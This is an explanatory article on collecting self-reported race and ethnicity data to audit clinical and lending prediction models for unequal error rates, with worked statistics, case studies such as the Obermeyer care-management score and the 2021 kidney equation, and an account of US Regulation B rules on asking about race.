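# Collecting race and ethnicity data to audit a model without using it to predict

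## What is collected, and what it may be used for

Organisations that use predictive models, such as hospitals, lenders and employers, often leave race and ethnicity out of the model's inputs. Some still ask people for this information to check whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups than about others. Because the answers could also be used to judge the people who gave them, the practice comes with rules, promises and a good deal of suspicion.

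Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, did this in 2024 with a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, supplied by the records-software company Epic, scores every adult in hospital from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes inputs including age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs and medication. Race is not among them, although the paper does not explicitly state that Epic excluded it. Patients had reported their own race and ethnicity to the hospitals, and the researchers used those answers from the health record to check how well the model performed for each group. The hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, so neither the scores nor the comparison could affect treatment.

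The comparison covered 198,494 hospital encounters. Dutta and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked patients, meaning the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it (0.5 is a coin toss, 1 is perfect). Under the definition of sepsis that the hospitals used to train the model, the figure was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for White patients. The researchers linked such differences to how common sepsis was in each group. Nobody could have calculated these figures without data on patients' race. They are mildly reassuring, but good ranking within each group does not guarantee that a single cut-off catches the same share of cases in all of them.

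In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a fairness audit of the same Epic model at four other US health systems, again using self-reported race and ethnicity. The model was live at these sites, and staff received its alerts. The analysis began in July 2025, months after the last of the 227,091 encounters, so the audit could not have affected those patients' care. Epic counted 731 hospitals using this version of the model in August 2025.

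### The basic terms

Race and ethnicity are protected attributes, meaning that the law forbids discrimination based on them. An audit measures how a model or decision process performs, in this case compared across groups. It usually compares subgroup performance, which is the model's accuracy or error rates calculated separately for each group.

One such rate is sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model correctly flags. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the sensitivity of a model used at UC Davis Health in California to predict which patients will need emergency or unplanned hospital care in the next year. Among patients who went on to have an unplanned hospital stay, the model flagged 51% of Black patients, 39% of White patients, and 30% of Asian American and Pacific Islander patients at the cut-off that staff use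 to pick patients for extra support.

Auditors often summarise such differences in one number. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) uses the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps between groups, the gap in sensitivity and the gap in false alarm rate (the share of people without the condition whom the model flags). At UC Davis, sensitivity is 0.511 for Black patients and 0.300 for Asian American and Pacific Islander patients, and the false alarm rates are 0.098 and 0.044 respectively. The gaps are 0.211 and 0.054, so the equalised odds difference is about 0.21.

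An organisation could not calculate any of these figures from a count of how many people of each race it deals with. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026), a survey study about hiring, describes what an auditor can do with each additional type of data. With demographic information alone, an auditor can check who is in the candidate pool. With hiring decisions as well, the auditor can compare how often each group gets an interview or an offer. Adding qualifications lets the auditor compare equally qualified people from different groups.

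Usually, someone must be able to link a person's answer about race to the model's output and to what later happened to that person. Even complete links leave out people who never reached the system. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the example of groups that were never offered support. Comparing error rates among current applicants will not reveal their exclusion.

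A proxy is an input, such as a postcode or surname, that carries information about a protected attribute. Health records contain many proxies. Roy and colleagues point to traces of neighbourhood conditions, access to care and earlier treatment, which can make a model's error rates differ by race even if the model never receives race as an input.

Purpose limitation means that an organisation that collects data for a stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Evaluation-only data falls under a stricter version of this rule, which lets the organisation use the data to measure a system but not to make or inform a decision about an individual. Notice is what the organisation tells people when it asks for their data, including why it wants the data, whether they must answer, who will see their answers and how it will use them.

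### Five uses of the same column

Once a hospital has collected people's answers about race, it can use them in at least five ways. These uses differ in how directly a person's answer affects what happens to that person.

The most direct use of race data is to feed it to the model as an input at prediction. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained the same model with and without race on 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Adding race lowered the predicted chance of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 points for White patients. Overall accuracy stayed at 76.8%. Including race can also help correct an underestimate of risk. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*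 examines a risk score affected by uneven reporting of family history. Without race, the score underestimated the risk of Black participants, who made up 66.1% of the higher-risk half. With race included, they made up 74.4%. Medicine has nonetheless been moving away from race as an input, as KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) documents.

A hospital can also leave race out of the score and apply a different cut-off to each group, for example acting at 50 for one group and 60 for another. In Roy and colleagues' tests on synthetic patients, separate cut-offs shrank the equalised odds difference in all 48 runs, by 0.285 on average. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved that when the gap between two groups' selection rates must stay within a limit, the most accurate rule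 includes group membership in its estimate of each person's chances and then applies a different cut-off to each group. Either way, staff or software must look up each person's race when deciding their case.

When race is an input to training only, developers use the column while they build the model, for example by penalising it for selecting one group more often, and the finished model runs without it. Lipton and colleagues show that such a model may still treat people differently by group. If the other inputs reveal group membership completely, the model can reconstruct the missing column and do anything that a model with access to it could do. If they reveal it only partly, the model can favour irrelevant traits that are more common in one group. The researchers simulated a firm that had always hired on work experience alone, in a world where women had less of it on average (5 years against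 11). A model trained to even out the hiring rates did so partly by rewarding long hair. It rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary model would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men. The example is artificial and concerns sex, but a model could use postcode as a proxy for race in the same way.

Developers can also use race data to choose between finished models. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) that developers can often build many models that are equally accurate overall but select different people. A lender could build twenty such models without using race, measure the gap in approval rates between racial groups for each, and deploy the one with the smallest gap. The lender would not use an applicant's own race to calculate their score, but it would have used the race data of a whole test population to choose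 the model that scores every applicant.

The least direct use is measurement alone, where auditors calculate and report the figures, as in the two sepsis studies. It is harder for an organisation that runs the model to stop there, because someone will read the report and have to decide whether to change anything. At UC Davis, the operations team used the same outreach cut-off for everyone, and kept it partly because the audit showed that it reduced potential bias among some groups.

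Organisations like to assure people that their answers are "not used for prediction". The assurance covers less of this ground than it seems to.

| Use | When the race data comes in | Does "not used for prediction" exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input at prediction | Each time the model scores a person | Yes |
| Separate cut-offs by group | Each time someone acts on a score | Yes, if "prediction" includes the final yes or no |
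| Input to training only | While developers build the model | Not clearly |
| Choice between finished models | When developers compare candidates | Not clearly |
| Measurement alone | When auditors calculate results | No |

Lipton and colleagues treat the yes or no that follows the cut-off as the prediction, so under their definition a promise not to use the data for prediction rules out separate cut-offs for each group. A vendor who counts only the score as the prediction could still use them, so a careful promise would mention cut-offs explicitly. The larger gap is training, which "evaluation only" rules out but "not used for prediction" does not. A patient who hears the second phrase would probably be surprised to learn that their answer had helped to shape the model. The hiring survey in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* made the same distinction,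 with one scenario for evaluation alone and another for evaluation and development. Choosing between finished models is harder to classify, and people who accept evaluation-only data disagree about whether it counts as evaluation.

### Telling people, and publishing the results

Disclosure can mean telling people why they are being asked about race, or publishing what the audit found. An organisation can do either without the other. Mass General Brigham's review board waived informed consent for the sepsis study because the risk to patients was minimal, so the researchers did not have to ask each patient about this use of the record. The results by race were still published in a medical journal.

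The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Regulation B (Equal Credit Opportunity)* (2003), a staff memorandum on US lending rules, describes a 1999 proposal for a notice to credit applicants. Lenders who chose to ask about race would have had to tell applicants that answering was optional, and that neither the answer nor a refusal would count in any aspect of the credit transaction. This wording is much stricter than "not used for prediction" because it also clearly rules out using race to set cut-offs.

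The best-known example of publication is in US mortgage lending, where lenders must report the race, ethnicity and sex of applicants, and a federal body publishes statements for each lender and totals by area. Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2019), in *Awareness in Practice*, credit the release of the 1991 figures with fuelling community activism and helping to change lenders' practices, though they add that it is hard to tell how much discrimination the data prevented rather than merely documented. Under the UC Davis framework, individual patients should be able to find out when a model is used in their care and how well it performs for their own group.

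### The dispute over asking at all

In 1976 the Federal Reserve barred most lenders outside the mortgage business from asking about race, on the premise that people cannot misuse what they do not know. Supporters of the ban told the regulator in a later consultation that a loan officer without the information cannot discriminate on it, that the question intrudes on privacy, and that some customers would take offence. The Justice Department and most of the federal financial regulators argued in the same consultation that a disparity cannot be corrected if nobody can measure it. *How Algorithms Discriminate Based on Data They Lack* (Williams, Brooks and Shmargad, 2018) goes further and argues that deleting or declining to collect such data can make discrimination worse, because it hides the bias. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews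 with 38 practitioners, most of them at technology companies. Few had direct access to data on race outside employment, health care and the occasional financial service, and most did not try to test for racial bias. The paper treats whether to collect the data at all as an open question.

The argument has lately spread to national statistics. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) reports on proposals to drop race and ethnicity from the 2030 US census and to end employer reports that cover roughly 50 million workers. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) urges hospital leaders to make disparities visible themselves while federal requirements narrow.

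Withholding race from a loan officer who handles applications by post removes most of what that officer could discriminate on, but withholding it from a model does less because the model still has the postcode and other proxies. In 2003, the Federal Reserve's staff recommended a compromise that would keep the general ban on collecting the data but make an exception for lenders who collect it to test their own compliance.

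## Why a model that leaves out race must still be tested by race

A model can be less accurate for one racial group than for another even after the race column is removed. The difference can come from the other columns, the outcome that the model predicts, or the mix of people in the training data, all of which stay the same. The overall accuracy figure usually won't show this difference.

### How the errors become unequal

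Suppose medical records understate illness in one racial group, and most of that group live in a few postcodes. A model trained on those records will learn to associate those postcodes with good health and give their residents low risk scores, even if it never receives their race. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measure how strongly ordinary inputs act as proxies for a protected attribute by training a second model to guess the attribute from them. More accurate guesses mean stronger proxies. Removing race from the first model's inputs doesn't change this result, because the second model guesses only from the other inputs.

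A proxy for race can pass on a fault that was already in the records. The fault is often in the target, the outcome that developers train the model to predict. They can rarely record what they care about, so they use a stand-in, such as arrests for crimes or diagnoses for disease. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, or doctors miss a disease more often in one group, the stand-in is less accurate for some people than for others, and even a model that predicts it perfectly will reproduce the error.

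A group can also have too few cases in the training data. Training reduces the total error across everyone in the data, so if nine patients in ten belong to one group, the model will mostly fit that group's patterns. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* cites the Framingham heart-risk score, which worked well for white populations of European descent but misjudged the risk of others.

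Having too little data from a group may matter less than people tend to assume. Ceccon and colleagues damaged the training data in seven datasets, five of tables and two of medical images, and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. They removed up to all of the disadvantaged group's members, and they switched up to all of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Removing people produced less discrimination than they expected from the literature. Wrong labels combined with strong proxies for group membership could do far more harm. Because the damage was artificial, the experiment cannot show how often each fault occurs in practice, but it is a reason to doubt that recruiting more people from a group will always fix a model.

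Finally, the same input can mean different things in different groups. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* gives the example of family history. In groups where relatives' illnesses often go unrecorded, a blank family-history field is weak evidence of low risk. A model without race has to treat the blank the same way for everyone.

### What the auditor calculates

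Take a model that flags patients as likely to be sick. For any group *g*, the auditor can calculate:

- **Sensitivity** = TP*g* ÷ (TP*g* + FN*g*), where TP*g* is the number of sick patients in the group whom the model flagged and FN*g* is the number whom it missed.
- **False positive rate** (the false alarm rate) = FP*g* ÷ (FP*g* + TN*g*), where FP*g* is the number of well patients in the group whom the model flagged and TN*g* is the number whom it left alone.
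- **Calibration**, which holds between groups A and B if E[Y | R = *r*, A] = E[Y | R = *r*, B] at every score *r*. Here R is the score, Y is what later happened, and E means the average. In words, people with the same score should turn out equally sick on average, whichever group they belong to.

Each formula requires the auditor to sort people by group before counting anything. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 sick patients, 900 from group A and 100 from group B:

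| | Sick patients | Flagged | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Group B | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 870 | 130 | 87% |

The overall figure of 87% is close to group A's because group A has 90% of the sick patients. Group B has 10% of the sick patients but 31% of those the model missed.

Without group labels, the auditor has only the bottom row. The 870 flagged patients could include anywhere from none to all 100 from group B, so an overall sensitivity of 87% is compatible with any sensitivity for group B from 0% to 100%. Group A's sensitivity would be 97% if none of group B were flagged and 86% if all were.

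### How many cases it takes

A sensitivity calculated from a sample is an estimate. A common approximation for its 95% interval, where *p* is the observed sensitivity and *n* is the number of sick patients in the group, is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For group B, √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) is 0.049, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.096, so the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Group A's interval runs from 88% to 92%. The two don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

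If group B had only 25 sick patients and the model flagged 15 of them, the sensitivity would still be 60%, but the confidence interval would run from about 41% to 79%. The model might be missing about a fifth of the group's sick patients or nearly three-fifths, and a hospital would presumably respond differently in each case.

The interval still excludes group A's 90%, but only because the gap in this example is so large. Had the model flagged 20 of the 25, group B's sensitivity would be 80%, with an interval from 64% to 96%, and the auditor could not tell whether the groups differed. With 25 sick patients, group B's observed sensitivity has to fall to 72% before its interval drops below 90%, but with 100 it only has to fall to 82%.

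Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many cases, and sensitivity is measured only on sick patients. If one patient in twenty has the disease, an audit needs about 500 patients from group B to find 25 who are sick, and about 2,000 to find 100.

Small samples also produce false alarms. If a group has ten sick patients and the model's true sensitivity for them is 90%, there is about a one-in-four chance that it will flag eight or fewer. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that standard audits often report false gaps in small groups defined by several attributes at once, such as race, sex and age, while their fixed thresholds miss real gaps in large groups. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest gap that could be detected in a group of a given size. Below that size is a "no-power zone", where there is too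 little data to settle the question. For small groups, Ferrara also replaces the usual approximation with Bayesian methods.

### A care-management score that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but the manufacturer excluded race. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, as a stand-in for medical need.

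The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They grouped patients by the race each had reported to the hospital, and linked each score to the patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and costs in the year the score was meant to predict.

At the 97th percentile of the score, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. To see how this affected access, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

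The score passed a different test on the same data, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. An auditor who had everyone's race but checked the score only against cost, its target, would have found little wrong. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of these patients had insurance, and the researchers discuss other likely reasons for the gap, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. They could find the problem only because they had both race labels and a measure of health separate from the target.

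They then trained three new models on the hospital's data without using race, changing only the target. Among the patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Each model also predicted the other two targets reasonably well, so a developer comparing them on overall accuracy would have had little warning that the choice of target could nearly double the Black share of the highest-risk group.

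Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of the score would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A model trained on a new target that combined health with cost, still without race as an input, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

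According to Government Technology, the product was UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro, and on 25 October 2019, the day the study came out, New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to the company's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes their argument that a score based on past spending favours white patients, who have had better access to care.

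Researchers have since used the case to test new methods. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses it to examine how the choice of inputs, as well as the target, affects which patients a score selects. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a method that could identify the least biased of the three targets from 1,024 patients, far fewer than in the original study. The researchers balanced this smaller sample by race, so they still had to know each patient's race.

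### The 2021 kidney equation

The care-management model was trained to predict the wrong target. In kidney medicine, researchers had a trustworthy measurement to predict, but the problem was an input.

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly means giving the patient a substance and tracking how quickly the body clears it, but laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Studies had found that Black participants had higher average creatinine than others with the same measured GFR, so the equation recommended by US guidelines multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. Critics objected that race is a social category and that the multiplier ignored the diversity within racial groups. In 2021 the equation's developers published a replacement,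 CKD-EPI 2021, which uses only creatinine, age and sex.

They fitted it to data on 8,254 people from ten studies and tested it on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, from twelve other studies. All the test participants had a directly measured GFR, and most of the studies had asked participants for their race. The table gives the median error of each equation in the test data, in millilitres per minute adjusted for body size.

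| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Old equation, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Old equation, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| New equation, without race, using creatinine and a second blood marker (cystatin C) | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Some hospitals had already stopped using the multiplier on their own, as shown in the second row. The new equation, in the third row, gives estimates that are too low for Black patients and too high for everyone else. The difference between the groups was 7.6, compared with 3.2 under the old equation with race. In a pooled test, these opposite errors would have partly cancelled out. The developers could see them only because the studies had recorded race.

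The developers also varied the share of Black participants in the fitting data from 0% to 100%. This changed the size of the error in each group, but the difference between the groups stayed the same. Including more Black participants could not have solved the problem, because the same creatinine value corresponded to different average kidney function in the two groups. Adding cystatin C helped much more.

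These errors are modest by clinical standards. In both groups, at least 85% of the new equation's estimates fell within 30% of the measured value. However, doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly by whether the estimate falls below 60, so small shifts move many people across that threshold. The developers calculated that the switch would raise the estimated share of Black US adults with the disease from 14.3% to 16.3% and lower the share among other adults from 11.7% to 10.3%. An estimate that is too low can bring earlier treatment, but it can also lead doctors to withhold medicines that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. An estimate that is too high can delay treatment and lead doctors to prescribe those medicines to patients they could harm.

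A task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended that every US laboratory adopt the new creatinine equation immediately, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. Later studies still found unequal errors. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pools several validation studies and reports that estimates from equations using creatinine alone were within 30% of the measured value for 82.6% of Black participants and 87.2% of others. In England, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* reports that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black patients than for white patients, but found no sign of such a difference for equations that included cystatin C.

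*Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease* studied British patients with kidney disease caused by diabetes. The 2021 equation's estimates were 7.6 too low for Black patients, in the same direction as the American error, and 7.5 too high for South Asian patients. The equation's developers had divided participants only into Black and non-Black, so their test could not show an error specific to South Asian patients.

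Evidence suggests that the switch makes little practical difference in some populations. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* applied the old and new equations to 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. The two agreed almost completely on who had chronic kidney disease, though the new one identified modestly more cases among people of African ancestry. But the study compared the equations with each other, not with measured kidney function, so its result does not show which was more accurate for each group. Even someone who agrees with the task force that race should be removed still needs race data to measure how its removal affects that accuracy.

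### When nobody has the records

The researchers in both cases could use race data that hospitals or earlier studies had already collected, but US federal agencies mostly cannot. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*, describe the federal government as a large experiment in data minimisation, the principle that organisations should collect and keep only the data they need. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what agencies may collect about individuals, how they may use it and when they may share it with one another. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, an agency that wants to add a question to a form must seek approval from the White House budget office and, typically, invite public comment.

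In January 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial and other groups equally, an order that President Trump revoked in 2025. Gupta, Wu and colleagues read the 25 available plans that agencies filed in response. In 21 of the plans, agencies listed missing demographic data as an obstacle. The researchers also examined ten agencies that handle large numbers of claims, from food assistance to patents. None systematically collected demographic data that it could link to its programmes' performance.

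Partial records can be almost as unhelpful as none. The housing department has demographic data on people who received certain disaster grants but not on everyone who applied, so it cannot compare approval rates across groups, much as an auditor cannot calculate sensitivity without the missed cases. In the food stamp programme, when applicants did not state their race, officials recorded a guess based on appearance, a practice that lasted into the 2020s. The tax authority does not ask for race, and Treasury officials say that confidentiality laws stop it from getting that information from the Census Bureau. Researchers had to estimate each taxpayer's race to study whether the authority audits Black taxpayers more often than others.

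Public opposition does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The government received 531 comments on how to carry out the order, and they called almost unanimously for more or better data. People who submit such comments are hardly representative of the public, though, and some agencies worried that asking about race would discourage applicants. Gupta, Wu and colleagues also found signs that some agencies and companies resisted collecting the data because the findings could bring lawsuits or bad publicity.

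Andrus and colleagues interviewed people from 26 organisations, and company staff described similar fears. Almost all the companies that collected their own data had users' age and gender, and they often used these to check for bias. Race was usually missing, although interviewees in every industry considered it important. One interviewee, who worked on social media products, said, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" Legal teams worried that measuring a disparity without a plan to fix it could create evidence against the company. Others expected users to react badly if firms they already distrusted with their data asked about their race.

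The interviewees were not a random sample. The researchers found many of them through professional contacts, and most worked in the United States. The study is good evidence of why audits by race do not happen, but it does not measure how common the problem is. Nobody could know how many of the untested products had unequal error rates without testing them.

An organisation may have race data and still struggle to fix a model that discriminates. Some interviewees said that at financial firms, a separate compliance team tested finished models for discrimination and sent back those that failed, without ever showing the engineers the race data. This protects customers' answers and makes the test harder to game, but it can leave the engineers with little idea of why their model failed.

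### What an error gap leaves open

Even with complete records and a large sample, a gap in error rates does not show what caused it. In the worked example, the model might miss sick patients in group B because their records are thinner, because their symptoms differ, because doctors diagnose them later, or for several of these reasons. Kusner and Loftus explain in a 2020 article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that several causal explanations can fit the same data equally well, so choosing between them takes experiments, expert knowledge or stated assumptions. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause in their case because they had the algorithm's inputs and target as well as its scores, which outside researchers seldom get.

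A difference in selection rates is even harder to interpret. A lender may approve fewer applicants from one group because its model is biased or because incomes differ between the groups, and Ferrara notes that the usual measures do not distinguish between these causes. Equal rates are also inconclusive, because a model can favour a group through one input and penalise it through another, so that the overall rates match even though individuals are treated differently.

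Error rates can also differ between groups without any fault in the score, because the outcome is more common in one group than the other (the groups have different base rates). Imagine groups C and D, with 1,000 people each, and a score that gives everyone a risk of either 60% or 20%. The score is exactly right in both groups, so 60% of the people given a 60% risk are sick, as are 20% of those given a 20% risk. Staff flag everyone with a 60% risk.

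| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60% and flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Scored 20% and not flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Sick | 400 | 280 |
| Sick and flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The score is perfectly calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet the model flags three-quarters of the sick people in group C and fewer than half of those in group D, because more people in group C are in the higher band. Similarly, in the UC Davis figures, Black patients have both the higher sensitivity and the higher false alarm rate. Differing base rates could produce that pattern, but the two rates alone cannot establish that they did.

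This is also why fairness measures conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group who are sick, and *v* the share of flagged people in the group who really are sick. Then, by simple counting:

false positive rate = sensitivity × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v*

If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same *v*, but the disease is more common in one of them, the formula implies that their false positive rates differ, unless the model raises no false alarms or detects no cases. More data or better engineering cannot make all three measures equal unless it eliminates false alarms, so an auditor has to decide which kind of equality matters most for the decision in question.

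Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration against health because the programme was meant for the patients with the greatest medical needs. Sensitivity would be a more natural choice for a sepsis alarm, where a missed case can be fatal. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* likewise cautions that patient populations and the consequences of errors vary between clinical settings, so applying a standard fairness measure without regard to context can do harm.

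Base rates legitimately explain some gaps, but an organisation can easily use them as an excuse because it calculates them from its own records. In the care-management data, Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. An auditor who defined need as high spending would have undercounted the Black patients who needed help, and could have used that undercount to explain why so few of them got it.

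## United States law: when asking about race is forbidden, allowed or required

US lending law forbids, allows or requires lenders to ask about race, depending on the loan and the reason for asking. A bank may not ask credit card applicants about race unless it is testing its own compliance with discrimination law, but it must ask mortgage applicants. These rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B and administered it until 2011, when responsibility passed to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

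The current text on what lenders may ask is in the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. In outline:

| Type of credit | May the lender ask about race? |
|---|---|
| Credit cards, car loans, personal loans | No, except in a self-test |
| Loans to buy or refinance the applicant's main home | It must ask |
| Other home loans, from lenders that report mortgage data | It must usually ask |
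| Small-business loans, from the largest lenders | It must ask from January 2028 |
| Small-business loans, from other lenders | Yes, if it follows the large lenders' rules |

A lender may also collect the data when a court order, a settlement with an enforcement agency, or a state or local law requires it.

The law treats asking about race separately from using the answer. Mortgage lenders, for example, must record applicants' race but may not let it affect their decisions. For decades the main exception was the special-purpose credit programme, which could reserve loans for a disadvantaged group and ask applicants whether they belonged to it. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, explains that under a rule in force since July 2026, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national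 origin or sex to define who qualifies for these programmes.

### Why mortgages got the opposite rule

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop discrimination based on sex and marital status, and added race two years later. When the Federal Reserve rewrote Regulation B to match, it barred creditors from asking about race for most kinds of credit. But because people had raised specific concerns about discrimination in home loans, it required mortgage lenders to record each applicant's race or national origin, sex, marital status and age. Enforcement agencies could then check how lenders treated different groups. In 1989 Congress amended the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act to impose a similar duty for a wider range of home loans, including home improvement loans.

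### The debate from 1995 to 2003

In 1995 the Federal Reserve Board proposed to lift the ban for loans other than mortgages. At the time, regulators were revising the rules on whether banks serve their local communities, and there was concern about lending to small businesses and small farms. Most commenters opposed the change. The Board withdrew the proposal in December 1996, saying the issue was so politically sensitive that Congress should decide it.

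The Justice Department and some financial regulators kept pressing, citing anecdotal evidence of discrimination in small-business and other lending. The Board asked for views again in 1998, and commenters were about evenly divided on the ban. In August 1999 it proposed to let lenders outside the mortgage business collect the data voluntarily. Using race to decide an application would have remained illegal. The Board received about 750 letters, and more than 600 of them addressed voluntary collection.

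According to the Federal Reserve staff memo of February 2003, the Justice Department and most of the financial regulators wanted the ban lifted, as did the housing department, small businesses and their trade associations, consumer advocates, community groups and a few banks. Most of the lending industry wanted to keep it. Individual consumers wrote in on both sides.

Supporters of collecting the data argued that it was needed to measure disparities. They also pointed to mortgages, where some believed compulsory collection and publication had already improved low-income and minority borrowers' access to loans. They expected lenders to learn from the figures which markets they were neglecting. Most supporters thought voluntary collection was too weak. Consumer and community groups generally accepted voluntary collection, but often as a first step towards compulsory reporting with common standards.

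Lenders feared that an option to collect the data would turn into pressure to collect it, and then into a costly legal duty. They also worried about lawsuits based on unreliable figures, and about losing offended customers to competitors who did not ask. Some said they would not collect the data even if the Board let them. Their best argument was that without uniform guidance on, for example, when a business counts as minority-owned, different lenders' figures might not be comparable.

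Some congressional commenters argued that ECOA itself barred the question, because it lists things that lenders may ask about, such as marital status, which implies that they may not ask about others. The Board replied that the list is there to let lenders use those answers in the credit decision, for example to work out who has rights in a property, without this counting as discrimination. On this reading, Congress banned discrimination, and the ban on asking is a tool that the regulator chose and can change.

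The Board followed its staff's advice and kept the ban. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003), the final rule published that March, gives its reasons. Letting lenders collect and use the data for any purpose would create some risk of discrimination, for instance if a lender questioned only some applicants. Data collected without common standards might also be unreliable. But the Board thought lenders should be able to check their own compliance, so it created an exception for self-tests.

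Neither side had much evidence. The regulators' examples of discrimination were anecdotal, and the Board said it believed the ban reduced discrimination but didn't measure by how much. Better evidence would have required the records that the ban stopped lenders from making. The Board's point about selective questioning is a good reason to reject optional collection, but not to reject a rule that makes every lender ask every applicant in the same way, as mortgage lenders already had to.

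### How a self-test works

Congress created the self-test privilege in 1996 to encourage lenders to look for discrimination and correct it. The privilege keeps the results from regulators who examine or investigate a lender under ECOA, and from applicants who sue under it. Before 2003, a lender could send in mystery shoppers who posed as customers and compare how staff treated them. The 2003 exception also let lenders ask real applicants about their race, which made it possible to test later stages, such as approvals and loan terms.

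The current conditions come from the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* and from the explanation that the Federal Reserve published with its 2003 rule:

- The lender must run the test voluntarily, and specifically to find out how well it complies with ECOA or Regulation B. Collecting mortgage data does not count, because the law requires it.
- The test must create new information that the lender could not derive from its existing loan files.
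- The Federal Reserve expected lenders to write a plan first, covering the test's purpose, method, location, types of credit and dates, and who would run it and analyse the results.
- The lender must tell applicants, among other things, that they do not have to answer.
- The answers must stay apart from applications, loan documents and other business records. Only the people running the test may use them, and nobody may use them in a credit decision.
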